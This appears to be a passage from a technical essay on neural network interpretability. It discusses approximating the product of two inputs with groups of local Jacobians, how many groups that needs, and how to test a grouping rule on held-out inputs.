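The product x1 x2 is harder, because its gradient changes continuously. Let x1 and x2 be independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1. Divide the range of x2 into K equal intervals, and in each one approximate the product by a fixed multiple of x1. This approximation misses 1/K² of the product's variance, which is all of it for one interval, 25% for two, and 1% for ten. Ten local descriptions are a good approximation, but the rule "the slope in x1 equals x2" is shorter and exact.

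The number of groups also grows quickly when a layer computes several products at once. If three products depend on three independent inputs in this way, and each needs ten intervals, grouping whole inputs takes 1,000 groups, while grouping separately for each product takes only 30 intervals. It may therefore be better to break the layer into parts first and look for groups within each part, though this requires knowing what the parts are.

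Jacobians computed at different inputs give a single account of the representation only if we have a rule that assigns each input to a group and a way to match directions in one group with directions in another. Without that matching, we can say that the network has a feature in each of two groups, but not that it uses the same feature in both.

The rule also has to be part of the explanation. For the function that returns the larger of two numbers, the rule contains the whole comparison. If the rule is itself a large neural network that sorts activations into clusters, we have moved much of the computation into a part we still don't understand.

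We can test a grouping on held-out inputs. For each input, we use the grouping rule to choose a group, predict the effect of a realistic step with that group's Jacobian, and compare the error with the errors from a single mean Jacobian and from the input's own Jacobian. If a small, fixed number of groups gives nearly as low an error as the inputs' own Jacobians, the local descriptions have combined into a general one. If we have to keep adding groups as we add inputs, the descriptions are closer to a list of separate cases.
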